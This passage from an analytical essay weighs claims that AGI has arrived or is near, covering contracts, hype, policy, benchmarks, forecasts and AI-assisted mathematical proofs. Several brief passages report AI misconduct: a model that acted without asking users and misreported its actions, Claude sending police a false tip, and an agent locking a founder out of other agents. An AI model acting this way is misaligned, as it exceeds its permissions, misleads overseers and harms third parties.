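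On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but gave up exclusivity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that Microsoft had traded exclusivity for certainty and no longer had to fear the AGI clause. Under the new terms, neither company had a contractual reason to claim or deny that OpenAI had reached AGI.

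This timing weakens the argument that the contract explains OpenAI's claims. While the clause was in force, OpenAI could have saved a great deal of money by establishing that it had built AGI, but it never triggered the clause. Its president said "we're there" four months after that financial incentive had ended. OpenAI's earlier silence doesn't prove that it was being scrupulous, since it may have doubted that a panel would agree or may have wanted to avoid a fight with its largest shareholder. The two companies had billions of dollars at stake in how AGI was defined. They tried using a sentence from a charter, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and eventually chose to do without a definition.

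### The promise of AGI as a way to raise money

OpenAI has other reasons to talk about AGI. At the time of the April agreement, it was valued at $852 billion and hoped to sell shares to the public, so it had to persuade investors that it would be worth even more.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI is central to how companies pitch to investors. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why the promise lasts. Ordinary hype presents a short window of opportunity and often ends in disappointment. He uses "deep hype" for promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check such promises now, so investors can stay excited for years. He also argues that it is easier for a vaguely defined technology to recover from a failure than for a narrowly defined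 one such as insulin. If people think AGI has failed at one thing, its promoters can always say that it was really about something else.

Together, the two accounts make roughly this argument:

1. The companies building the largest models need enormous investment in data and computing power.
2. The promise of AGI helps them raise it, because nobody can put a ceiling on what AGI would be worth.
3. The promise is vague and lies in the future, so today's failures look temporary and nobody can refute it.
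4. Governments that believe the promise help the companies and neglect the harm that existing systems do.
5. The companies therefore gain from talking about AGI whether or not it is near, and their word is weak evidence that it is.

The promise of AGI plausibly attracts money, but neither account separates its effect from the appeal of products that customers already pay for. Microsoft gave up exclusivity to secure a share of ordinary sales, so at least one large investor valued the existing business. Of the large American companies in the count mentioned earlier, only Meta used AGI terms about its own business in its annual report. Companies may find the promise more useful in interviews than in documents they have to defend to regulators.

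The idea that nobody can refute the promise applies to some statements more than others. It holds for a prediction that AI will cure all disease at some point. But Hassabis forecast AGI within two to three years, which people can check before the end of the decade. Brockman's claim that "we're there" is even easier to test because it is about the present, and researchers began testing it the same day. A company that says AGI has arrived needs something else to promise next, which may be one reason why superintelligence has become so popular.

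AI Now also complains that talk of AGI distracts from the shallowness of present models. Companies sometimes excuse a failure by pointing to the next model, and sometimes they are right. With Astra, the poor first scores on ARC-AGI-3 soon proved to be a temporary problem, though saying so earlier would have sounded like a sales pitch. Other failures have lasted much longer. It seems best to judge the excuse case by case, by asking how long the company has been using it and whether the problem has shrunk.

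Even if every premise is true, the argument only gives us a reason to discount a company's claims, and doesn't show that they are false. A drug company gains when doctors believe its drug works, and some drugs do work. Doctors reasonably discount the company's assurances and ask for trials. Similarly, we should give little weight to Brockman's personal belief that OpenAI has reached AGI, and more to the results from ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis. Those results don't show that Astra is AGI, but that is because of what they measure, not because OpenAI needs money.

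### Warnings, and the people who gain from doubt

The companies have also said things that seem bad for business. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit superintelligence is one example. According to a column in Infobae, an Argentine news site, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, admitted in September that the company has no plan yet for making a superintelligence share its makers' values.

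AI Now thinks such warnings are promotional too. When OpenAI introduced itself in 2015, it said that human-level AI could bring benefits, and do damage, on a scale that was hard to imagine. AI Now argues that both boosters and people who fear extinction present AI as immensely powerful, which makes it more attractive to investors and to governments worried about China. The argument has some merit, because warning that a product is dangerous implies that it works well. But if boasts and warnings both count as marketing, nothing a company says could be evidence against the argument.

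Actions that companies take at their own expense are better evidence. According to Infobae, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because in tests it sometimes acted without asking the user and did not always report its actions accurately. A company that cared only about appearing to have AGI would probably have released it. OpenAI may also have feared that releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would cost more than a delay, but even that would mean it took the faults seriously enough to give up sales.

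Sceptics can have interests as well. Microsoft is the clearest case, because for several years it would have lost money if OpenAI had convincingly built AGI. Companies that sell AI to businesses for everyday work, such as Cohere, IBM and Mistral, plausibly do better when customers think they need a modest system now than when they wait for AGI. If an executive at one of them calls AGI a distraction, that deserves as much scepticism as an OpenAI executive's claim that it is imminent. People outside the industry also have interests, though smaller ones. A professor who has spent years predicting that language models will fail has a reputation to protect, and ARC Prize would have less to do if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

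Discounting everyone who has a stake in AGI claims would leave very few people to listen to. A more practical approach is to ask those who have a stake for evidence that someone without one could check.

### A government changes the word

AI Now argues that governments treat AGI as a race they have to win and put other concerns second. It accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of doing this. It also describes Eric Schmidt dismissing AI's harm to the climate because, in his view, people are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change. By his reasoning, governments should build more data centres and hope that AGI will solve the problem.

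In September 2026 the American government went further and adopted "super intelligence," a term for something beyond AGI, as its name for AI. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake." A week later he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI." According to IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*, the order applies to official letters, websites, reports, policy papers and public statements. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts or grants.

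The White House justified the new name in a fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, saying that it "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today." But under the order, super intelligence covers exactly the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, as Infobae paraphrases it, includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for human-defined objectives. It sets no minimum level of ability. The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence."

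The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legal wording for a federal definition of super intelligence and to advise whether it should replace the definition of AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the definition was to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier." A system at the frontier this year might therefore not qualify in three years, even if it had not changed. IBTimes UK says the proposal was to go to the president, whereas DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'* says it was to go to Congress.

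The deadline fell on 28 November. IBTimes UK noted the date two days later but did not mention a proposal, so it is unclear whether the adviser submitted one. Trump criticised a Fox News presenter that day for saying "artificial intelligence," and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company disclosures, would soon make his term mandatory. The commission had announced no such rule. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis, and could face a First Amendment challenge. If the commission did impose one, we could not judge companies' ambitions by whether their filings mention superintelligence.

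The order shows that a government can officially use a grand term without any system having met a test for it. It is weaker evidence that AI companies steer policy. According to the Straits Times, Trump wanted to improve the public's low opinion of AI, and Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* adds that he wanted to calm fears about its risks that industry leaders themselves had raised. He also seems to have taken a personal interest in the wording. According to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, he invited his followers to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence, then picked none of them.

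### Six traps for researchers

Someone could accept that the companies are sincere and still think AGI is a bad goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue against using AGI as a single distant aim to guide the whole field. They describe six traps that make it difficult to choose good research goals, and say that AGI makes each of them worse.

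Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they have the same goal. If Hassabis and Huang both told a conference that they were working towards AGI, the audience might think they wanted the same thing, even though their definitions have almost nothing in common. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement itself. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but many of them acknowledge it.

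A vague goal can also lead to bad science, because almost any result can look like progress towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize researchers who saw evidence of "imagination" in a model that could connect objects with their wider visual context, because using the everyday word skips the question of whether the model's ability corresponds to the human one. Brockman's use of ARC-AGI-3 has a related weakness, since OpenAI had not named a score that would count as AGI.

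The trap of presuming value-neutrality is treating a partly moral or political choice as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. Its impartial-looking formula rests on a decision that intelligence means earning rewards, and mathematics can't settle whether those rewards are worth pursuing. The problem is easier to see in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at economically valuable work. By the usual measures of economic value, caring for a stranger's elderly father for wages would count toward that standard, but caring for one's own father unpaid would not.

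In a goal lottery, luck or incentives decide what researchers pursue. Researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by people. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that could do many calculations at once had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that benchmarks create a similar problem today, because a record score brings money and prestige even if it is a poor guide to how useful a model will be. They worry that researchers now chase high scores on the ARC puzzles too, though Chollet designed the puzzles partly to encourage new approaches.

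Generality debt builds up when researchers rely on a system's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. It is analogous to technical debt in programming, where a shortcut saves time now but causes more work later. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including doing many kinds of task, accepting many kinds of data and surprising people. It also cites the argument that a system meant for every environment is hard to test properly. An inspector can check whether a lift safely carries its maximum load, but a system advertised as able to do anything has no equivalent figure to check.

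Finally, normalized exclusion means leaving out people whose knowledge or interests should help to set the goals. One of the paper's examples is the $100 billion test, in which two companies reportedly agreed in private that AGI would count as achieved when it made enough money, even though AGI could affect almost everyone. The cost of computing power also excludes researchers, because even leading universities have only a fraction of what the large companies use.

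These are real problems, but AGI does not seem to be the main cause of all of them. The paper's examples of exclusion include facial recognition and software that assesses defendants before trial. Both are tools built for specific purposes, and their makers still left out the people affected. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes the traps worse, and they support this with examples and argument. They do not compare laboratories that pursue AGI with similar ones that don't, so it is hard to know how much would improve if everyone stopped using the term.

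### Many goals instead of one

Some critics of AGI as a goal recommend that researchers state their goals precisely, pursue many of them by different methods, and let more people help choose them. A hospital research group might aim to reduce how many fractures tired doctors miss on X-rays at night. Another group could try to halve the electricity that a language model uses, and a third could study how children learn words from a few examples. Each group could find out whether it had succeeded, and if one goal turned out to be a mistake, work on the others would continue.

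Some people would prefer to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this seriously and credit *Levels of AGI* with separating disagreements that earlier definitions had confused. But they argue that people value AGI largely because it offers a unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think "intelligence" and "general" have such strong associations that careful definitions will not stop people from projecting their hopes and fears onto the words.

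If the field does want a unifying goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is more appealing than AGI but no more precise, and everyone from Altman to AI Now could endorse it and still disagree about everything else. That looks a lot like an illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that established methods can show whether a technology meets people's needs, such as asking the people who use it. But those methods work well because they apply to a particular technology and particular needs, so researchers would be relying mostly on the specific goals, not the unifying one.

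A more serious objection is that the broad goal has produced results. OpenAI was aiming at AGI in 2018 and later released ChatGPT and Astra. A laboratory that only wanted better translation would have had little reason to train a model on text of every kind to see what else it could do. One model can now translate, write software and summarise a contract. Anyone drawing up a sensible list of specific goals in 2018 would probably have assigned those tasks to three separate projects. An aim too vague to test may have left researchers free to pursue whatever worked.

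The history is more mixed than this suggests, though. Modern language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and tested mainly on the specific goal of translation. Broad goals have also failed. AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s hoping for general advances in AI, with disappointing results. People are more likely to remember the ambitious programme that gave them ChatGPT than the ones that failed. Nobody can test whether useful general-purpose models would have appeared anyway if researchers in the 2010s had pursued different goals.

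The field can pursue many goals while some laboratories work on AGI, so the practical dispute is about how much of the field's money, talent and computing power those laboratories should get. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to spread computing power more evenly. The success of general-purpose models is a good argument for giving AGI a substantial share, but a much weaker one for telling a researcher who studies fractures or electricity use to work on AGI instead.

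## The case that AGI is not near, and its record so far

Someone can think AGI is a perfectly good goal and still doubt that anyone will reach it soon. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. A system needs certain abilities to be AGI.
2. Systems built with present methods lack some of these abilities.
3. Nothing in sight will supply the missing abilities in the near term.

If all three premises are true, nobody will build AGI within about five years. One missing ability is enough for the argument to work, so a sceptic who was wrong about reasoning could still be right about memory. The third premise is the hardest to defend, because it is a forecast about what thousands of researchers will fail to find.

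Marcus has argued that AGI is not near for longer than most. In October 2025, he listed a run of setbacks for LLMs in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) and called anyone who thought the current paradigm was close to AGI "delusional." He and other sceptics mostly point to four abilities they think LLMs lack: learning from experience after training, reasoning reliably about unfamiliar problems, coping with the physical world, and working dependably for long periods.

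### Learning after training

Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how an LLM responds, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. But when the session ends, it loses anything it has worked out unless other software saves that information and feeds it back in later. A new employee who learns in March that a client hates phone calls will still know it in June without such help.

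This is what Hassabis means when he says that models do not learn continually. Context windows have grown much larger, but Tom's Guide notes that assistants can still lose track of important details over a long conversation.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for both sides. Astra did far better at the unfamiliar games when the harness saved its reasoning, so a model with fixed weights can learn a good deal within one session if it can remember that session. The results do not show whether Astra would get better at new games after playing many others, as a person probably would.

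Saved notes may be enough for facts and plans, but they seem less promising for skills. A violinist, for example, could not regain her technique by reading notes she had written about it. A model also has to reread its notes each time, and it has limited room for them.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it requires lasting memory or continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues test for lasting memory, and Hassabis treats continual learning as essential. The strict reading of OpenAI's charter requires continual learning in practice, because holding a job for months involves learning along the way. Learning within a session might satisfy Chollet's definition. Chen and colleagues do not require lasting memory.

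### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

Marcus's main technical objection is that neural networks can fail badly under distribution shift, when new cases differ in kind from the examples they learned from. They usually do well on cases that resemble those examples, but a program that has only seen cows in green fields may not recognise one on a beach. Marcus told the Royal Society in a lecture that he had written about the problem in 1998 and had seen it many times since, according to R&D World. He mentioned models that could not label the parts of an elephant and models that drew five hands when asked for three.

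Marcus blames the design of LLMs, which predict sequences from large amounts of data. He thinks prediction of this kind is only one of the things a mind does, and he would rather build hybrid systems whose parts work in different ways. In *Game over*, he also cites a June 2025 Apple study, which he says confirmed that even models trained to reason step by step had not overcome distribution shift.

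The evidence has changed more on this ability than on the other three. In early 2025 the leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles, and the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. By September 2026 Astra, with its memory intact, had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3, on which no model had reached 1% in March, and had scored close to full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Developers can train models for a particular kind of puzzle, but Astra can't have memorised the private games in ARC Prize's official test.

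Forecasting is another useful test, because nobody can put the answers to next month's questions in a model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. One system now outranks them on prediction-market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May, the top human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still beat individual bots on live questions, and that most claims that bots had caught up came from tests on questions already resolved. The institute's ranking is more recent, so the models may have improved in between, though the two comparisons also used different people and questions.

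Sceptics have a stronger case on the word "reliable", because Astra still hallucinates a good deal. This matters less in mathematics, where a program can check hundreds of attempts at a formal proof and keep one that works, but no program can check a wedding plan that way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

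Almost every definition of AGI requires some ability to reason about new problems. Huang's definition, building a billion-dollar company, is an exception because an AI could meet it with one lucky app that copies an old idea. Fewer definitions require an AI to reason about new problems reliably, and Hassabis's is the clearest example of one that does.

### Coping with the physical world

LeCun objects that LLMs learn about the world mostly from descriptions of it. A child learns that cups fall by pushing one off a table. A system trained on text can repeat what people have written about falling cups, but LeCun thinks it needs an internal model of how the world behaves, which it could learn from video and use to predict the results of its own actions.

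Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, used those cars as an example in October 2025, saying they were "nowhere near done." Few were on the road, and he suspected that people in remote control centres were helping them more than passengers realised. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published favourable crash data, but its cars operate only in chosen areas, and avoiding crashes is only part of driving well. Driving is also a fairly routine job compared with nursing or plumbing.

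The striking results of 2026 all came from work on a computer, so they leave LeCun's claim about the physical world largely untested. Marcus has long treated cooking as a good test. In a bet he offered Elon Musk, one of the tasks was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen (Marcus and Wadhwa 2022).

A sceptic who expects robots to remain poor cooks may well be right, but that prediction does not contradict Brockman or Mollick, whose definitions of AGI cover only work on a computer. Hendrycks, Chen and their colleagues also require little or no physical skill. Of the definitions discussed so far, Gubrud's and the strict reading of the charter depend most on physical work.

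### Working dependably for long periods

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same ones. The model tends to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to these results to find the 50% horizon, the task length, measured by the time people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model may finish such a task much faster than a person would.

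For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in spring 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon about 3 hours. Suppose a model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours would be 0.5^(t/16), and it would reach 80% at

t = 16 × log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 5.2 hours.

The measured figure is lower, so Mythos must fail at short tasks more often than it would if the risk were steady, presumably because some of them are hard for it for reasons other than length. Even if the risk were steady, which is the more generous assumption, a company that wanted 99% success could give the model only tasks no longer than about 14 minutes.

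*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that METR's collection had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. With so few long tasks, nobody can measure a horizon well beyond 16 hours, which explains the "at least" in the figure for Mythos. The employee no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the instructions very precise.

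The trend favours the optimists, but models are still unreliable enough to support the sceptics. The 80% horizon would have to double about two and a half times to rise from 3 hours to 16. That gap is much smaller than the gap between 2025 and 2026 reasoning seemed to be, but METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

A dependable worker must also avoid doing damage. In October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions by its models, according to a summary of The Verge's coverage in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Claude had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a company founder who said that an agent running on Astra 6.2 had taken over a group of other agents and locked his co-founder out. These are single incidents, so they don't show how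 often such failures happen. But an office would not keep an assistant who occasionally gave police false information, even if the rest of the assistant's work was excellent.

Hassabis's demand for consistency and the strict reading of the charter both cover the ability to work autonomously. *Levels of AGI* does not require it, since a system could reach a high level while someone supervised every step. Chen and colleagues do not require it either.

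### Whether anything in sight could fill the gaps

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that AGI is near because, he argues, computation is a physical process and chips are running out of easy improvements. Moving data around a chip takes time and energy, and engineers have used most of the one-off tricks, such as storing numbers with fewer digits. If each further gain in ability takes several times as much computing power, and that power stops getting cheaper, scaling must eventually become unaffordable.

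One good year does not refute Dettmers's argument, because it is about how long progress can last. The argument also does not cover improvements that need no extra computing power. For instance, saving Astra's reasoning between moves raised its score without any change to the model.

Memory software or Marcus's hybrids might supply what models lack. If hybrids work, they would strengthen his case against pure LLMs but weaken the case that AGI is not near, because he will have identified a plausible way to reach it. Understanding AI mentions a third possibility, that models good at mathematics may be able to speed up AI research, but adds that nobody knows whether they can.

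### The proofs of autumn 2026

In October 2025, Marcus listed mathematics as one of the embarrassments for LLMs, just after Hassabis had publicly corrected an OpenAI researcher's exaggerated claims about what the company's models had proved. Late that year, a single solution that had not yet been peer-reviewed was still news, as in The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

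By May 2026, an OpenAI model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a moderately famous problem. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Understanding AI counts it as solving one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* is more cautious, describing the result as a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid and listing the Poincaré conjecture, which people solved, as the only Millennium problem settled.

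In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, 377 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) and 706 according to Understanding AI. The most important was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists who worked through the proof found that it needed no new concepts but combined known ideas in a way nobody had noticed. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already followed from the weaker form.

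The full Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero). These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Anthropic described that progress as a by-product of asking Claude for the full proof.

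On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found one. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He did not publish a version for people to read, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to confirm that it is the right statement. In this case neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what volunteers did over the following day:

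- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.
- The checkers worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the files could not have tampered with the result.

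The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community formally certifies proof of the Riemann hypothesis"). The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for one important family of functions, but not the broadest versions.

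The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this casts no doubt on the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass, so the institute could not award the prize before late 2028.

Claude's share of the credit is less clear. Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so he used a chain of transformations instead. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he does not yet fully understand its parts of the proof. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes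 New York Times comments in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier for people to learn from.

The same day, Alessandro Masullo, who works independently in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had been writing for almost twelve years without AI. His former supervisor finds it credible. If the proof holds up, one determined person could prove the hypothesis, but that would not make it an easy test for a machine.

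The proof is strong evidence that a model can contribute to solving a problem outside its training data. Marcus might fairly reply that Lean is a symbolic system of the kind he wants to combine with neural networks. Because a human expert guided the work and a program could check it, the proof is much weaker evidence that Claude could work unsupervised on a task that has no such check.

### The forecasts

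The survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave no date for AGI, but several people have. Karpathy said in October 2025 that it was a decade away. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, but by May 2026 he was suggesting an earlier date of about 2030, or possibly sooner.

| Who, and when | Forecast | What would count |
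|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey, March 2025 | "Scaling up current approaches" unlikely to produce AGI | No date given |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About ten years | Includes agents that really work |
| Hassabis, December 2025 | Five to ten years | The full range of human cognition |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | Within "the next couple years" | Almost any intellectual task on a computer, with gaps |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | The full range of human cognition |

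In ten months, Hassabis moved the later end of his range for AGI's arrival from 2035 to 2029. He attributes part of the change to progress on agents, and he is well informed. But he runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

Forecasters with no product to sell have a mixed record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey for 2025. The combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that forecasters overestimated the best model's score on a well-known programming benchmark, expecting 88% when it scored 81%, and underestimated performance on a test of hacking skills.

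They did worse on mathematics in 2026. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. One surprise does not discredit that forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

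### Who has been wrong

The optimists have missed several dates. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as "mostly false." Victor Taelin, a programmer, defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could, and offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have it by the end of 2025, but it did not. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later defended this as true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with, a narrower claim than most listeners had understood him to make.

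Some of these misses look smaller now. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong about the model, but missed the date by only about eleven months.

Marcus was right that GPT-5 would disappoint. His October 2025 headline that AGI was not imminent has also held up so far, under a demanding definition of AGI. His reasons have held up less well. He thought LLMs could not solve unfamiliar problems, but within about a year they had mastered unfamiliar games and contributed to historic proofs. ARC Prize made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it expected machines to keep needing more moves than people.

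Broadly, the optimists misjudged when AGI would arrive, and the sceptics misjudged how long particular obstacles would last. Neither record is good enough to settle the date, because an obstacle can be overcome sooner than expected without bringing AGI, and people who have been too hopeful for years can eventually be right.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks as a test of these expectations. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

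A single system does not have to do every task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Modest tailoring is allowed, using perhaps $1 million in computing power and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

| Task | Signs by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
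| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Astra itself accepts only text and images, so it would need help with the sound |
| Answer questions reliably about a new novel | Forecasters thought this very likely before 2030 |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing anything | Hallucination is still common |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra did so with simple grid games |
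| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Hallucination again, although software can check citations |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents have written large programs, but not perfect ones |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Critics disagree about even short passages |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | The same weakness in prose may apply |
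| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann proof may be important enough, but Alpöge steered it |
| Turn written proofs into formal ones | Claude has done this for new results; the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 |

The bet is still open, and the judges may take months to decide. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. That forecast predates the results of 2026, so it is not an estimate of his chance today.

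Creative writing could decide the bet, because Brundage can lose only two of the ten tasks and still win. If models still cannot write prizewinning books and screenplays at the end of 2027, he will have to win the other eight, including the discoveries. thezvi considers AI writing remarkably bad, and quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has found it very hard to get good prose from the models. But Dan Hendrycks, who led the ten-domain definition, thinks Google's new Gemini Neon writes very well.

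Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AGI exists by most definitions, since hardly any people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book either. A win for Brundage would be more informative, because both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus could not easily say afterwards that the tasks had been too narrow.

### Which premise has weakened most

The first premise, that AGI needs certain abilities, has hardly changed. Lasting memory and physical skill are still necessary under some definitions and irrelevant under others, as they were before 2026.

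The second premise, that present systems lack some of those abilities, is weaker than it was. The claim that LLMs cannot reason about problems unlike those they trained on is no longer plausible. But the premise still holds under the demanding definitions, because models still have trouble retaining what they learn and working reliably without supervision, and the year's records contain almost no evidence about physical work.

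The third premise, that nothing in sight will supply what is missing, has weakened most. In October 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that LLMs would soon cope with unfamiliar problems, but by the following autumn they often did. Anyone who now expects memory and dependability to remain unsolved until the early 2030s needs to explain why these problems will take longer. One reasonable explanation is that models improved fastest where a program could check their answers, and nobody has a comparable way to check a year of ordinary office work. That makes AGI within five years uncertain, but the sceptics set out to prove a much stronger claim.

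## The case that AI is useful without AGI

AI can be useful without AGI. A tool is worth having if it does some task well enough and cheaply enough, and present AI already does many tasks well enough for somebody. A firm choosing software this month therefore does not need to know whether AGI will arrive within five years. Few people on either side of the AGI debate would reject this modest argument.

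It is hard to decide what counts as "well enough" and "cheaply enough." A transcription program that makes three mistakes a page is fine for a student's lecture notes, but a court would have to pay someone to check every line, and that checking is part of the tool's cost. Mollick estimates in One Useful Thing that Claude Fable 5.2's paper on company registrations would have taken people months, while he spent less than an hour on it. That hour doesn't include the checking the paper still needed, so the total time for a publishable version is unknown.

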